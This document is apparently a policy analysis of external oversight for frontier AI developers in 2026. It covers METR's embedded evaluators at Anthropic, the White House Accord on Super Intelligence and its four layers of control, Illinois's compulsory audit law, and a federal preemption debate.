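| Illinois audit law | Auditors can report failings | Yes, on paper | The duty to undergo an audit binds, but an auditor's objection does not stop a release |

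The letter can only add pressure. Amodei linked to it in his September essay, where he argued that companies should slow their improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, so companies that want to slow down together may need permission.

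Anthropic committed to the first step. By 15 October, six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove certain narrow kinds of information, and METR can publicly question a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

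Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors work inside large banks. But bank supervisors belong to agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, whereas METR can only publish. Even legal power may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

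The company also picks its evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back still has a reason to be lenient. An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. From 2009 to 2011, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

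Anthropic proposed something similar in a policy framework it published in June. The framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent what The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls "evaluator shopping". No such system existed when Anthropic chose METR. An assignment system would need several competent evaluators to choose from, because if one evaluator inspected every developer, any danger it missed would go unnoticed everywhere.

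In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation including compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Laws like these could make a refusal binding. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that the reports and audits would have "teeth". He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy, which suggests that a less scrupulous company could easily satisfy the letter of such a law. He also says that companies, to protect trade secrets, have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

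### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: technical monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

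The four layers are not independent, so they protect less than four separate checks would. The board committee depends on reports from the internal team and the auditor, and both mainly check the company's own monitoring. If the monitoring fails to record something, all four layers may miss it. The accord would work better if the auditor ran its own tests.

Most of the accord had not yet been carried out in early December. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies must form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they must set minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim for each board committee to have met to review compliance. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director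 of national intelligence, oversees the government's task force. The accord gives him no power to punish a company that misses a deadline.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. If a model caused serious harm and its developer had never hired an auditor, the victims' lawyers could point out that its competitors had promised to hire one. That would give companies a reason to comply, although a court would judge their conduct only after the harm.

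### Illinois and the question of overlap

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators modelled it on similar bills in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The largest developers must have their safety practices independently audited every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). They must also assess catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*).

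None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the law should cause few errors of omission, except where compliance takes time away from other work. It should mainly reduce how long errors last, because a company would find it harder to keep an incident quiet for months. But annual audits are infrequent for this industry, since a company could train and release several models between them.

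Congress might remove the Illinois audits before anyone learns whether they work. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It also reports that a November summary by one of the bill's sponsors said more protective state laws would stand, so the bill's effect is unsettled. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for consistent national rules because conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption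 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Schruers has a good point about rules that contradict each other, such as different definitions of an AI product. The point is weaker for audits, because one thorough audit could satisfy several states if they agreed to accept it. A federal law could set a minimum and let states demand more, which would keep some overlap between authorities. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a single national rule, a gap in that rule would leave every state exposed, and no state could try a different rule to see if it worked better.
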